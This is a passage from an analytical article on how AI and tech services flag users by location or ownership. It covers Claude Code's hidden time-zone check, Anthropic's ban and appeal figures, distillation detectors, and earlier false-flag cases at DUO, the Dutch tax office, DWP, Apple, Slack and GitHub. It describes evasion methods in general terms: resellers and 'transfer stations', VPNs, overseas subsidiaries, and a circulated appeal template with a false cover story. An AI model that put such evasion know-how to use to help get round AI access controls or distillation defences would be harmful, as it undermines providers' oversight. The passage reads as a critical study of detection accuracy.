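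Claude Code marked the student's requests only because she used a gateway and kept her laptop on Shanghai time. It would not have marked them if she had used a private subscription without a gateway. The check therefore affected far fewer emigrants than a rule that flagged every computer set to Shanghai time would have.

The Lyon office's mark would be a mistake if the manufacturer owned only 40% of the French company, because a .cn domain doesn't indicate the size of a stake. An independent French consultant working through a Chinese client's gateway would have sent the same mark as the client's own staff.

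One mark is weak evidence, but Anthropic could have learned more by counting marks for each gateway. If 2,000 people use a university's gateway and 60 of them keep their clocks on mainland time, 3% of its users send dates with slashes. For a reseller with customers in Shenzhen, the share might be 90%. A rule based on these shares would flag the reseller but not the university. It could also wrongly flag a small laboratory in Boston where eight of the ten members came from China and had never changed the time zone on their laptops. Because a gateway often sends everyone's requests under one account, a ban could shut out the other two members too.

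### Anthropic's explanation and the Chinese warning

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the check on X. According to The Decoder, he called it an experiment, launched in March, to "prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would do so in the next day's release.

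The lists partly support his account. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's answers. Those three names head the keyword list, and many of the listed domains appear to belong to resellers. But resale and distillation explain the entries for a retailer or a video site less well. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes such companies anyway, so the check may also have helped to find their staff. The time zone test indicates a user's location, which by itself is not evidence of resale or distillation.

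The critics disagreed about how bad this was. LegitMichel777 called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust" and doubted that the check was useful, since skilled attackers could easily get round it. Thereallo did not consider it malicious, but thought a tool with access to people's files should openly disclose such a check. Schmalbach accepted that Anthropic had real reasons to look for unauthorised resellers, and rejected the label "spyware" in favour of "covert route fingerprinting". *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, reached a similar conclusion and found no public evidence that Claude Code had taken anything beyond the marks.

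The Chinese government described the check more harshly. On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, run by the industry ministry, warned of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), the warning said the tool could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent. The marks themselves contained less, since the only sign of location was whether the clock was set to mainland time. But Thereallo's extract shows that the same background text includes the user's email address if Claude Code has it. The warning may have meant this address, which anyone who received the text could use to link a mark to a person.

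The database, a Chinese government platform, advised people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. Upgrading meant they would go on using a product that Anthropic does not offer in China. Anthropic responded that users in China were never supposed to have it (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That is a fair reply to a programmer in Shanghai, but not to an eligible user like the student in Boston.

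### What happened to the marks

No public evidence shows what Anthropic did with the marks. Schmalbach inspected the program but did not record live traffic, and noted that a mark reaches Anthropic only if the gateway passes it on. Antiy thought it reasonable to suspect that Anthropic's servers used the marks to block people or give them worse service, but said that outsiders could not verify this.

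Anthropic did close many Chinese users' accounts at about that time. A blogger wrote in *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu on 1 July, that Anthropic had banned almost all users in China within a couple of days. The blogger had lost one of two paid accounts. The timing is poor evidence that the marks caused the bans, because the check had already been running for three months and Anthropic by then had the stronger protections that Shihipar mentioned.

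The harm to the student depends on how Anthropic used the marks. If it only counted them to measure resale, she lost some privacy. If it suspended gateways because of them, she and her colleagues could have lost a tool they were entitled to use, without learning that her clock had contributed.

### The market for access

Anthropic's controls have not kept Claude out of China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a June 2026 WIRED article, reports that startups, researchers and technology enthusiasts there have found increasingly sophisticated ways to use it. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model early that month, Chinese social media quickly filled with impressions of it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told WIRED that Chinese software developers overwhelmingly prefer tools such as Claude Code, and that Chinese models are six to nine months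 behind American ones.

Sellers offer accounts on the shopping site Taobao and in illicit markets on the messaging service Telegram. Newer businesses called "transfer stations" buy access to Claude's programming interface outside China and resell it to users inside. They target startups and other professional customers who want steadier access than a bought account provides. Because a transfer station is a gateway, the hidden check was best suited to detecting its customers.

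Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites the Washington Post's finding that unauthorised sellers charged $1 a month for access to free models and as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100 a month. A seller who paid the full $100 would need nine customers paying $12 each to cover the cost of one subscription.

Some sellers also collect customers' requests and sell the logs, which other developers can use to train models, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A restricted user may therefore pay less than a legitimate subscriber but give up privacy. The service is also less reliable. WIRED reports that users in China frequently complain of sudden suspensions, even after taking the precautions that usually work with other Western AI services. Evasion can therefore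 be cheap and common even while Anthropic catches many of the people who try it.

In its accusation against the three Chinese developers, Anthropic said it had detected more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. A busy programmer could send that many messages in a few weeks, so many of these accounts may not have looked unusual on their own. Anthropic must have found the pattern by linking accounts, and its figures leave out any it failed to link.

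Resellers in China may also be breaking Chinese law. Rules in force since August 2023 require security assessments and registration for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. A reseller that offers an unregistered foreign model to the public therefore risks action by Chinese regulators as well as by Anthropic, which gives it another reason to keep changing its name and address.

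### Companies with offices abroad

Large companies have less need for Taobao. Chang's (2026) *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* cites a July Financial Times report that Chinese firms including Ant Group and ByteDance had bypassed the restrictions through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure as one of the cloud services and reports that Anthropic was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke its rules.

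Overseas subsidiaries are hard to detect because their signals can all be accurate. An engineer at a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is in Singapore, and her network address, clock and company bank card correctly indicate that. Anthropic excludes her because of who owns her employer. The hidden check could have flagged her only if the subsidiary used a gateway with a recognisable name. Even that clue disappears if she connects through a cloud platform that handles the customer's account and receives the traffic first.

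Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June of distilling Claude on a large scale, responded to the discovery by banning Claude Code. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026), published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, reports that the company told employees on 2 July that they could not use the tool in the office from 10 July. Alibaba's notice cited the risk of a backdoor. Belanger reports that a source gave Reuters another reason, which was that Alibaba could face legal and compliance problems if it were caught breaking Anthropic's terms, whereas individuals can evade location checks cheaply and have little to fear if Anthropic notices. Alibaba also has its own coding tool, Qoder, to promote.

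### Who remains visible

When restricted users evade a check, they drop out of the marked group, but the eligible users in it remain. This *selection effect* cut the precision of the imaginary service's time zone check from 55% to 17%. Thereallo made the same point about Claude Code, writing that the feature "mostly punishes the exact people who are easier to fingerprint", meaning ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups.

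Whether people disguise a signal depends on how much effort and money it takes and what they gain. Changing a clock setting is easy and free. Finding out that it matters takes skill, but a reseller can do that once for all its customers. Restricted users can therefore leave the marked group without technical knowledge or much money, since $12 may be enough to hire someone who has both. A company can avoid suspicion by working through a subsidiary that it opened for other reasons. The people still marked are restricted users who haven't heard about the check or don't care, and eligible people such as the student in Boston, who doesn't know that her clock makes her look like a reseller's customer.

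The argument applies less well to the months before the discovery. Users would not have changed a setting to evade a check they had never heard of, although some restricted users had probably already changed their clocks because they feared other checks. From April to June, the check may therefore have caught a reasonable cross-section of restricted users who relied on gateways. This is the best argument for keeping the check secret, and it also means that Anthropic lost most of the check's value when Thereallo published the code.

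Some restricted users also stop using the service. If Alibaba's staff obeyed the ban, the publicity may have driven away more restricted users than the check identified. Nobody has published the number of marked requests before and after 30 June, so the only evidence for a selection effect here is the incentives and the market that serves them.

Secrecy also hurt eligible users, because neither the student nor her university knew that Anthropic was reading time zones. If Anthropic had announced it, resellers would have adapted within days, but the student could have reset her laptop's time zone, or her university could have explained why some of its users were on Shanghai time.

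## Bans, appeals and official audits

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This total covers bans of every kind, and Anthropic does not publish how many accounts it has closed because of a user's location or who owns the user's employer. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those months, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, equal to 10.6% of appeals and 0.37% of bans.

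The earlier totals were much smaller. The late 2024 count comes from a February report by Anthropic (2025), and the next count from an August update by Anthropic (2025). No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects companies' enforcement figures, reproduces Anthropic's count for the second half of 2025.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
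|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

From the end of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have started banning people on grounds that are easier to rebut. For example, an adult suspected of being under 18 can prove their age with a driving licence, whereas someone suspected of fraud has no comparable document.

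The Transparency Hub also changed how it describes the figures. In 2025 it mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, but the 2026 page adds the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which contains the rules on location. If Anthropic only then began to include regional bans, some of the growth comes from counting more kinds of bans.

### Why neither percentage is an error rate

Neither 0.37% nor 10.6% estimates the share of bans that were wrong.

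The 11.4 million banned accounts belong to people with very different reasons to appeal. A spammer who loses 10,000 automatically created accounts will create more instead of appealing. If 10 million of the banned accounts were automatically created by spammers, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining bans, compared with 0.37% of all bans. Anthropic does not publish the number of such accounts, so the reversal rate for real people could be close to either figure.

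Most people with a good case may never appeal either. Let *a* be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and *w* the share of those who win. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, then

wrong bans = reversals / (a × w).

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Of those, share who win | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 1 in 5 | Half | 420,000 | 3.7% |
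| 1 in 20 | One third | 2.5 million | 22% |

All three rows fit the published counts. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since paying subscribers would have more reason to appeal. But many users have free accounts, and opening another one may be easier than writing to the company.

Restricted users sometimes win their appeals too, which pushes the estimate the other way. *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, describes an appeal template that circulated on the Chinese forum LINUX DO in August 2024. Users were to present themselves as Americans who needed a relay because they were in China on business. One forum member wrote an appeal based on the template and recovered an account he had not used for eight months. TMTPost reports that another user got his account back with the single sentence "I use it for coding."

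In January 2025, Anthropic banned an account that a paying user called NoobNoob had held for more than a year. He opened another using the same network route and card, and the company banned it within a minute of his subscribing. Anthropic then reinstated the old account with an apology, and he subscribed again with the same route and card without trouble. If he was in mainland China, the original ban was correct, and Anthropic's statistics count its reversal as a success for the appeals process.

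A ban can also be right under one rule and wrong under another. TMTPost reports that one user, who knew Claude was not available in mainland China, wrote to it only in English for a long time. Anthropic eventually banned him because its system judged him to be under 18. He said he could have accepted a ban for being Chinese. If he proves he is an adult, reviewers who check only his age will readmit a restricted user.

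Calculating the false flag rate requires an exact count of wrong bans and the number of eligible accounts, which the Transparency Hub does not give. If there were 420,000 wrong bans, as in the second row, 3.7% of the people banned would have been banned by mistake. The false flag rate would be 0.42% if there were 100 million eligible accounts.

### What other services publish

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about bans and appeals. *No AI Lockout* found figures on OpenAI's transparency pages for government requests and reports of child abuse material, but no table of bans and appeals comparable to Anthropic's.

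According to No AI Lockout, Google said in November 2025 that it had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80% and was resolving 99% of appeals within 24 hours. Google did not give the original error rate, so advertisers cannot tell how likely a suspension is to be wrong. An 80% cut could take the rate from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2%.

YouTube offers a better comparison, although its figures concern videos rather than accounts. According to its copyright transparency report, Content ID, the system that looks for copyrighted material in uploaded videos, made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won about 60% of those disputes. The roughly 2.2 million successful disputes were 0.3% of all claims, close to Anthropic's 0.37%, but people who disputed a YouTube claim were nearly six times as likely to succeed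 as people who appealed against an Anthropic ban.

Much of that difference may come from the procedure. A disputed YouTube claim goes back to the claimant and lapses if the claimant does not respond in time. Someone who appeals to Anthropic has to persuade the company that banned them. A low success rate may therefore mean that the original decisions were good or that the burden of proof is heavy.

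The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires many platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is and how often they reverse decisions after complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only for the features of the Claude.ai website that fall within the act. It does not cover, for example, a software company in Munich that loses access to Claude's API.

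### Revenue from customers found in breach

Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. With revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Anthropic disclosed it as part of its plan to list its shares, because a company has to warn investors about income it might lose.

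These customers paid for the service while breaking its rules, so the figure is some evidence about the users Anthropic missed, at least for a time. It leaves out those the company never identified and includes any it wrongly accused. It also combines resellers and developers who copy Claude with customers who broke rules unrelated to countries. TMTPost thinks Chinese users obviously contributed a considerable share, but the filing gives no breakdown to confirm this.

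Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement might reduce revenue and growth, but could not say when or by how much. EconoTimes notes that the estimate does not mean all this business will be lost. Still, an operator that earns 5% of its income from customers in breach has a commercial reason to tolerate some missed users. This incentive works against the pressure to flag too many people, which is strongest where a firm fears a sanctions penalty. It also probably favours large accounts, since closing a free account loses the company almost no revenue, even if the ban is wrong.

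### A detector with a published error rate

Anthropic has published an error rate for a detector of attempts to copy Claude by distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) estimates that new defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The defences include a two-stage classifier that detects requests meant to extract Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps before an answer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives the classifier's false positive rate as below 0.1%.

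The rate is per request, not per person. The classifier may wrongly block up to 100,000 of every 100 million legitimate requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were independent, a programmer whose coding agent sends 500 requests a day would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal on any given day. Over 20 working days, she would get ten wrong refusals on average.

The number of wrong refusals matters because, according to Radar Digital, Anthropic's accounts with recurring extraction attempts face tighter usage limits and possible bans. Radar Digital also reports that the company has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. If a service banned any account with ten flagged requests in a month, the programmer would have a 54% chance of losing her account in a month without having done anything wrong.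 Anthropic presumably uses a more careful rule, such as one based on the share of an account's requests that the classifier flags. That share would be about 0.1% for her and much higher for a distiller.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a classifier that misreads one request will probably misread similar ones. Wrong refusals would therefore fall repeatedly on a few customers, while most would never see one. A company that runs the same test questions through Claude after every software change is likely to be among those affected. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports an anonymous and unverified complaint from a firm that suspected such testing had prompted Anthropic's distillation accusation against it.

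Precision again depends on how rare the target is. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of 16 million distillers' requests, the scale of the campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones:

| Honest requests | Distillers' requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 14.4 million | 1.6 million | 90% |
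| 16 billion | 14.4 million | 16 million | 47% |
| 160 billion | 14.4 million | 160 million | 8% |

The actual error rate may be well below 0.1%, which would improve the figures in every row. Meanwhile, customers bear part of the cost. Anthropic's developer documentation says the company bills for refusals in three categories, including attempts to extract reasoning, even if the refusal comes before any output. The reason it gives is the low volume of false positives in those categories. According to Radar Digital, the charges began on September 24.

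Any such rate also depends on how the company decided which flags were false. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic detector, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On the model Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so if both programs make the same mistake, such as taking a security teacher for an attacker, it is not counted as an error.

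Both detectors judge what users ask for. Anthropic has published no error rate for its judgements about where users are or who owns their employers. Those judgements would be harder to check, since a reviewer can't confirm a user's location by rereading the conversation.

### The Dutch student grant

None of these company figures shows whether people of one origin are wrongly flagged more often than others. To check, an auditor needs to know the origins of the people flagged and of everyone else. Governments can sometimes make this comparison because their statistics offices have records of where residents and their parents were born.

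Dutch students who lived away from their parents could receive a larger grant than those who lived at home. The student finance agency, DUO, sent inspectors to some of their addresses to check that they lived there. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help choose whom to visit. The profile scored students on three factors, giving higher scores to vocational students than to university students, to younger students than to older ones, and to those whose address was closer to their parents'. It did not include nationality or birthplace.

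In June 2023 the Dutch investigative platform Investico and the broadcaster NOS reported that almost all the clients of lawyers representing accused students had a migration background. This was reason to investigate, but it did not establish the proportion among all accused students, since those who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest. DUO stopped using the profile. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, then examined it using totals by origin from Statistics Netherlands, so the auditors did not need to know any individual student's origin.

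*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which used data on more than 250,000 students. Students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores more often than students of Dutch origin, although the profile did not use migration background as an input.

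Modest differences between groups on each input can combine into a large gap. In an invented example, 60% of students in one group are in vocational education and 50% live near their parents, compared with 40% and 30% in another group. If the two facts are independent within each group and only students with both score high, 30% of the first group and 12% of the second score high. The first group's rate is 2.5 times the second's, although neither input differs by more than a factor of 1.7. An access check that flags only users with both a foreign clock setting and a foreign language setting multiplies differences in the same way.

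The government accepted that this was indirect discrimination. The accounting firm PwC, which investigated for the ministry, found that DUO had not properly substantiated its choice of inputs. The education minister apologised in March 2024. That November the government announced it would repay more than 10,000 students, at a cost of about €61 million. The same month, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory and therefore illegal.

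DUO never withdrew a grant because of the profile alone. It used the profile to help decide whom to check, and an inspector's findings came before any fine. The Dutch authorities did not accept this as a defence. An online service that uses clock and language settings only to decide who must show a passport could make the same argument, but a private service in another country would not automatically have the same legal duties as DUO.

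The measurement is harder to copy, because no statistics office can match the email addresses of Claude's users with their parents' birthplaces. Holstege and colleagues tested a method for cases where data on origin are missing. It sorts people into clusters by their recorded characteristics and looks for clusters that the system flags unusually often. Applied to DUO's students, it pointed to the same disparities as the data on origin. Experts still have to work out who is in a suspicious cluster. Because the search picks out the most extreme cluster, it can also find a gap by chance, so the result has to hold on data that the search did not use. A service could run this method on its own records without asking anyone where they come from.

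### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the student case, other facts were indirect signs of origin, but the Dutch tax administration used nationality itself when it looked for fraud in childcare benefits. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, with Dutch citizenship as one indicator, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores.

Foreigners who live lawfully in the Netherlands can qualify for the benefit, so citizenship was only a proxy for eligibility. The data protection authority, which reported on the case in 2020, objected that the tax administration could have used less intrusive information. It also found that the administration still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier, and had searched by nationality when it suspected organised fraud. In one case, the administration received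 a tip about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality and looked up the nationality of 6,047 applicants. At least 97% of those applicants were not under any individual suspicion.

Besides running extra checks, the administration demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits, often over small errors in their paperwork, and drove many families into debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021.

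The authority examined which data the tax administration used and whether it needed them. Using nationality unnecessarily was enough to break the law, so the authority did not have to show how many innocent parents of each nationality the model had flagged. Unnecessary use of data is easier to establish than a false flag rate. Similarly, an outsider could read Claude Code's hidden check and see that it contained two time zones for mainland China without knowing how many people it had marked. But that check looked for evidence of location, which Anthropic's rules do concern, whereas Dutch citizenship did not affect whether a lawful resident could claim the benefit.

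### The British benefits department's analysis

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested one of its machine-learning models for fairness. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model flags requests that may be fraudulent and refers them to staff. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's February 2024 analysis through a freedom of information request, and The Guardian reported on it that December.

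The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the published version, the department blacked out details such as which groups did worse. It had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. The department considered the system reasonable and proportionate, mainly because a person makes the final decision, and kept using it.

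Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a disparity. If the model referred 2.0% of 500,000 British applicants and 2.1% of 500,000 foreign ones, the difference would be highly significant, though few people would notice it. If it referred 2% of one group and 10% of the other, the consequences would be serious. The blacked-out figures would show which situation is closer to the truth. An online service could withhold its own figures using the same argument, that publishing them would help fraudsters. The argument has some merit when the figures reveal which inputs to fake, but a referral rate by nationality hardly does that.

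The defence that staff make the final decision works only if they have better evidence than the model and are willing to overrule it. Figures for another of the department's systems suggest that reviewers often do overrule a model. An algorithm marks housing benefit claims as high risk, and local councils then review them. In a pilot, 64% of the marked claims turned out to be incorrect. In general use, the figure was 37% in 2020–21, 34% the next year and 37% the year after, according to data obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. About 200,000 people with correct claims had them reviewed in those three years.

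Wrongly flagged claimants kept their benefits if the review was done properly, so the human check prevented most of the harm, but they still had to find their payslips and bank statements again. The department knows these percentages only because councils investigated the claims and recorded what they found. A service that bans the accounts it flags, and hears back only from the 3.5% who appeal, would still rely on the figure from its pilot.

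## Reports from people wrongly flagged, and what identity checks changed

Online services seldom publish figures like those of the British councils, so outsiders learn about particular mistakes mostly from people who lost access and complained. These accounts are most useful when the company later admits the error. They are little help in estimating how often errors happen, and some of the people complaining may have been restricted users, possibly including the person in the best-known case.

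### Farsi in an Apple Store

In June 2012 Sahar Sabet, a 19-year-old American citizen, went with her uncle to an Apple Store in Alpharetta, Georgia, to buy an iPad. An employee heard them speaking Farsi, the main language of Iran, and refused to sell it to them. "Our countries have bad relations," he told her, according to *Customer*, the local WSB-TV report that made the case known.

The iPad was a gift for a cousin in Iran. Apple's policy, which a manager showed the reporter, prohibited supplying its products to Iran without the US government's permission, so the decision depended on where the goods were going. If the employee knew about the cousin, he applied the policy correctly, and the language had only prompted his questions. PAAIA's *Does Apple Discriminate Against Iranian Americans?* (2012), a statement by an Iranian American organisation that looked into the case, could not establish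 how he learned of the destination. PAAIA concluded that Apple had not deliberately discriminated, and lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, who had spoken to Sabet, reached a similar conclusion.

A less famous case is better evidence of a false flag. Zack Jafarzadeh told WSB-TV that another Apple Store in the Atlanta area had turned him away while he was helping an Iranian friend buy an iPhone. The friend was studying in Atlanta on a visa. Jafarzadeh said that they never mentioned taking the phone to Iran and that nobody asked where it was going. If his account is right, the employee treated their language as proof that the phone would be exported. PAAIA found the facts less clear in this case and declined to comment until it knew more.

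Important details have since dropped out of the story. In 2020 the digital rights group EFF described a customer Apple refused to sell a laptop to after an employee overheard her speaking Persian (Farsi), but it didn't mention the cousin in Iran. EFF also quoted the State Department's response to the case, that no US law or policy stops Apple from selling to someone who will use the product in the United States, even an Iranian citizen. That clearly covers a sale to Jafarzadeh's friend but not the sale of an iPad meant for Iran.

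Apple's telephone staff apologised to Sabet and told her she could buy the iPad online. Buying online would have prevented the false flag in Jafarzadeh's case, because no employee could have overheard the customer. It would also have allowed the export that Apple's policy prohibited.

### Slack and visits to Iran

Slack, a workplace messaging service, changed how it applied US sanctions on 19 December 2018 and closed the accounts of many Iranians living outside Iran. Boing Boing's *Slack reportedly bans Iranian users, even if they're not in Iran* (2018) quotes the notice, which said that Slack had identified the account "as originating from" a sanctioned country and was closing it immediately. Techdirt's *Slack Banning Random Iranian Ex-Pats* (2018) reproduces complaints from users. One, a PhD student in Canada with no teammates from Iran, asked where Slack got its information about his ethnicity.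 Another had visited family in Iran and used Slack there.

Slack admitted "a series of mistakes" in *An apology and an update* (2018), published two days after the change. The company said it had no information about anyone's nationality or ethnicity and had relied mainly on locations derived from IP addresses. It had already restored most of the accounts it closed by mistake. The Associated Press's *Slack* (2018) reports that the company would not say how many users were affected, and that people in Canada and Belgium had complained of losing access after merely visiting Iran.

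The student's suspicion and Slack's denial are compatible. The IP addresses probably located people correctly, but Slack seems to have treated an old login from Iran as a sign that the account was still based there. Suppose 26 emigrants each visit Iran for a different two weeks of the year. On any given day about one of them is there, and a check of current IP addresses would restrict only that person. A check of the past year's addresses would restrict all 26, and 25 of those flags would be wrong even though every login was located correctly. Because most people who visit Iran regularly have relatives there, the false flags would fall largely on people of Iranian origin.

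To fix this, Slack said it would block connections from sanctioned countries but leave travellers' accounts open, so that they could use Slack again after leaving. Errors in the location database also do less harm this way, because a user placed in the wrong country loses access only until their IP address changes.

### GitHub's restrictions of 2019

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts linked to Iran, Crimea, Cuba, North Korea and Syria on 25 July 2019. Many users received an email citing US trade law and lost access to their code without warning, according to Al Jazeera's *Locked out*. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* reports that GitHub's signals for identifying these accounts included IP addresses and payment history. It also describes the case of Shahin Sorkh, a student and developer whose GitHub-hosted blog post about programming in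 Iran attracted wide attention on 20 July and disappeared five days later.

Not everyone who complained had been wrongly flagged. Anatoliy Kashkin, a Russian citizen, said he lived in Crimea, so GitHub had located him correctly. Iranians who had emigrated received the same email, although they were eligible under the rule GitHub described, which was based on location and residence. Nizek, a software company in Kuwait, is harder to classify because some of its developers worked from Tehran. GitHub currently restricts an organisation's account if its key individuals or its membership show "sufficient ties" to a sanctioned place, so a company's eligibility can depend on whom it employs.

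GitHub reversed many of the controls after three days. People it had wrongly flagged could also appeal, but the form asked whether they had visited any sanctioned country in the past 24 months, and why. To correct GitHub's mistake about their location, they had to send a photograph of themselves and a copy of an identity document, which was more personal information than GitHub had needed when they signed up. Errors continued, and in January 2020 EFF reported that GitHub had closed the account of a computer science professor at a Canadian university.

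Developers in Iran waited more than 17 months for GitHub to restore full access. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* announced on 5 January 2021 that the US government had granted a licence covering all GitHub services in Iran. Developers in Crimea still have only limited access.

Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, tried to measure how the restrictions affected 5,743 developers who gave Iran as their location. They found that 34% stopped contributing during the restrictions and that almost 96% of those later returned. But they had already removed everyone who made no contributions in 2022, which would exclude most developers who left GitHub for good. The 96% figure is therefore of little use, and the 34% is probably too low. The paper also says that those who kept contributing found a way around the restrictions, but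 many may have just used the public parts of the site, which GitHub reopened or never closed to individuals. The study doesn't measure false flags, since an Iranian in Toronto who listed Toronto on his profile would not be in the sample.

### Why publicised mistakes get quick repairs

In 2013 the accommodation site Airbnb removed an Iranian living in Switzerland. EFF reports that he replied to Airbnb's email immediately, heard nothing for ten days, and then posted a screenshot on Twitter. Airbnb called him within hours and later reversed its decision.

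| Case | Signal | Mistake | Remedy | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2012 | Farsi overheard in a shop | Treating a language as proof of export, in the second customer's case | Apology to the first customer, who could buy online | Days for the first; none reported for the second |
| Airbnb, 2013 | Not disclosed | Removing an Iranian who lived in Switzerland | Reversal | More than ten days |
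| Slack, 2018 | Mainly IP addresses | Apparently treating past visits as a present link | Accounts restored, new rule for travellers | Two days for most |
| GitHub, 2019 | IP addresses, payment history | Restricting Iranians who had emigrated | Partial reversal, appeal with identity documents | Three days for many controls |

These repairs are probably faster than usual. Newspapers and campaigners pick up the cases that spread on social media, and companies have the most reason to fix those quickly. Someone who complains only to customer support, in a language the support staff don't read, may wait much longer and would not appear in any such table.

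The selection also affects how common the errors seem. Ten people might post about wrongly losing their accounts whether 20 people lost them or 5,000. A complaint can show that a particular error is possible, and a copy of the notice shows what the company told the user. Slack confirmed the errors but didn't say how many there were.

### What people lose

The most serious loss in these cases was people's own work. Slack's users had no time to back up their conversations. An Iranian user asked GitHub whether he could retrieve the code from his PhD projects, and promised to delete his account afterwards. GitHub understands the law to forbid it from letting restricted users download or even delete their private code. People with free individual accounts can only make it public, permanently. That is acceptable for a hobby project but may ruin a company whose code is its main asset. Meduza reports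 that one of the Claude users who complained in 2026 could still export his chats after the ban.

Some people also lose money. Nizek had paid GitHub regularly and afterwards paid to keep copies on its own servers. Meduza does not report whether the Russian in New Zealand got a refund for the Claude subscription he had just bought. His complaint is about being charged shortly before a ban, which is different from being billed after one.

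People also find it hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason. Slack cited sanctions in its notice but gave no evidence, so the student in Canada couldn't know whether to explain a holiday, a colleague's location or a mistake in an address database. In 2026 a user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that its systems had found "a large number of signals" that broke the Usage Policy, and that staff had reviewed them. The team didn't identify any of the signals.

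Fear of being flagged can also change how people speak and write. Jafarzadeh advised other customers not to mention Iran when buying an iPhone. According to EFF's 2013 article, Google at one time refused Persian-language advertisements regardless of where the advertiser or its customers were, so an Iranian restaurant in Los Angeles could not have advertised to its customers in Persian. There is less evidence that users of AI services censor themselves. The Chinese user who wrote to Claude only in English was in mainland China and was trying to avoid a ban. Eligible emigrants may do the same, though nobody appears to have surveyed them.

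### Applicants mistaken for North Koreans

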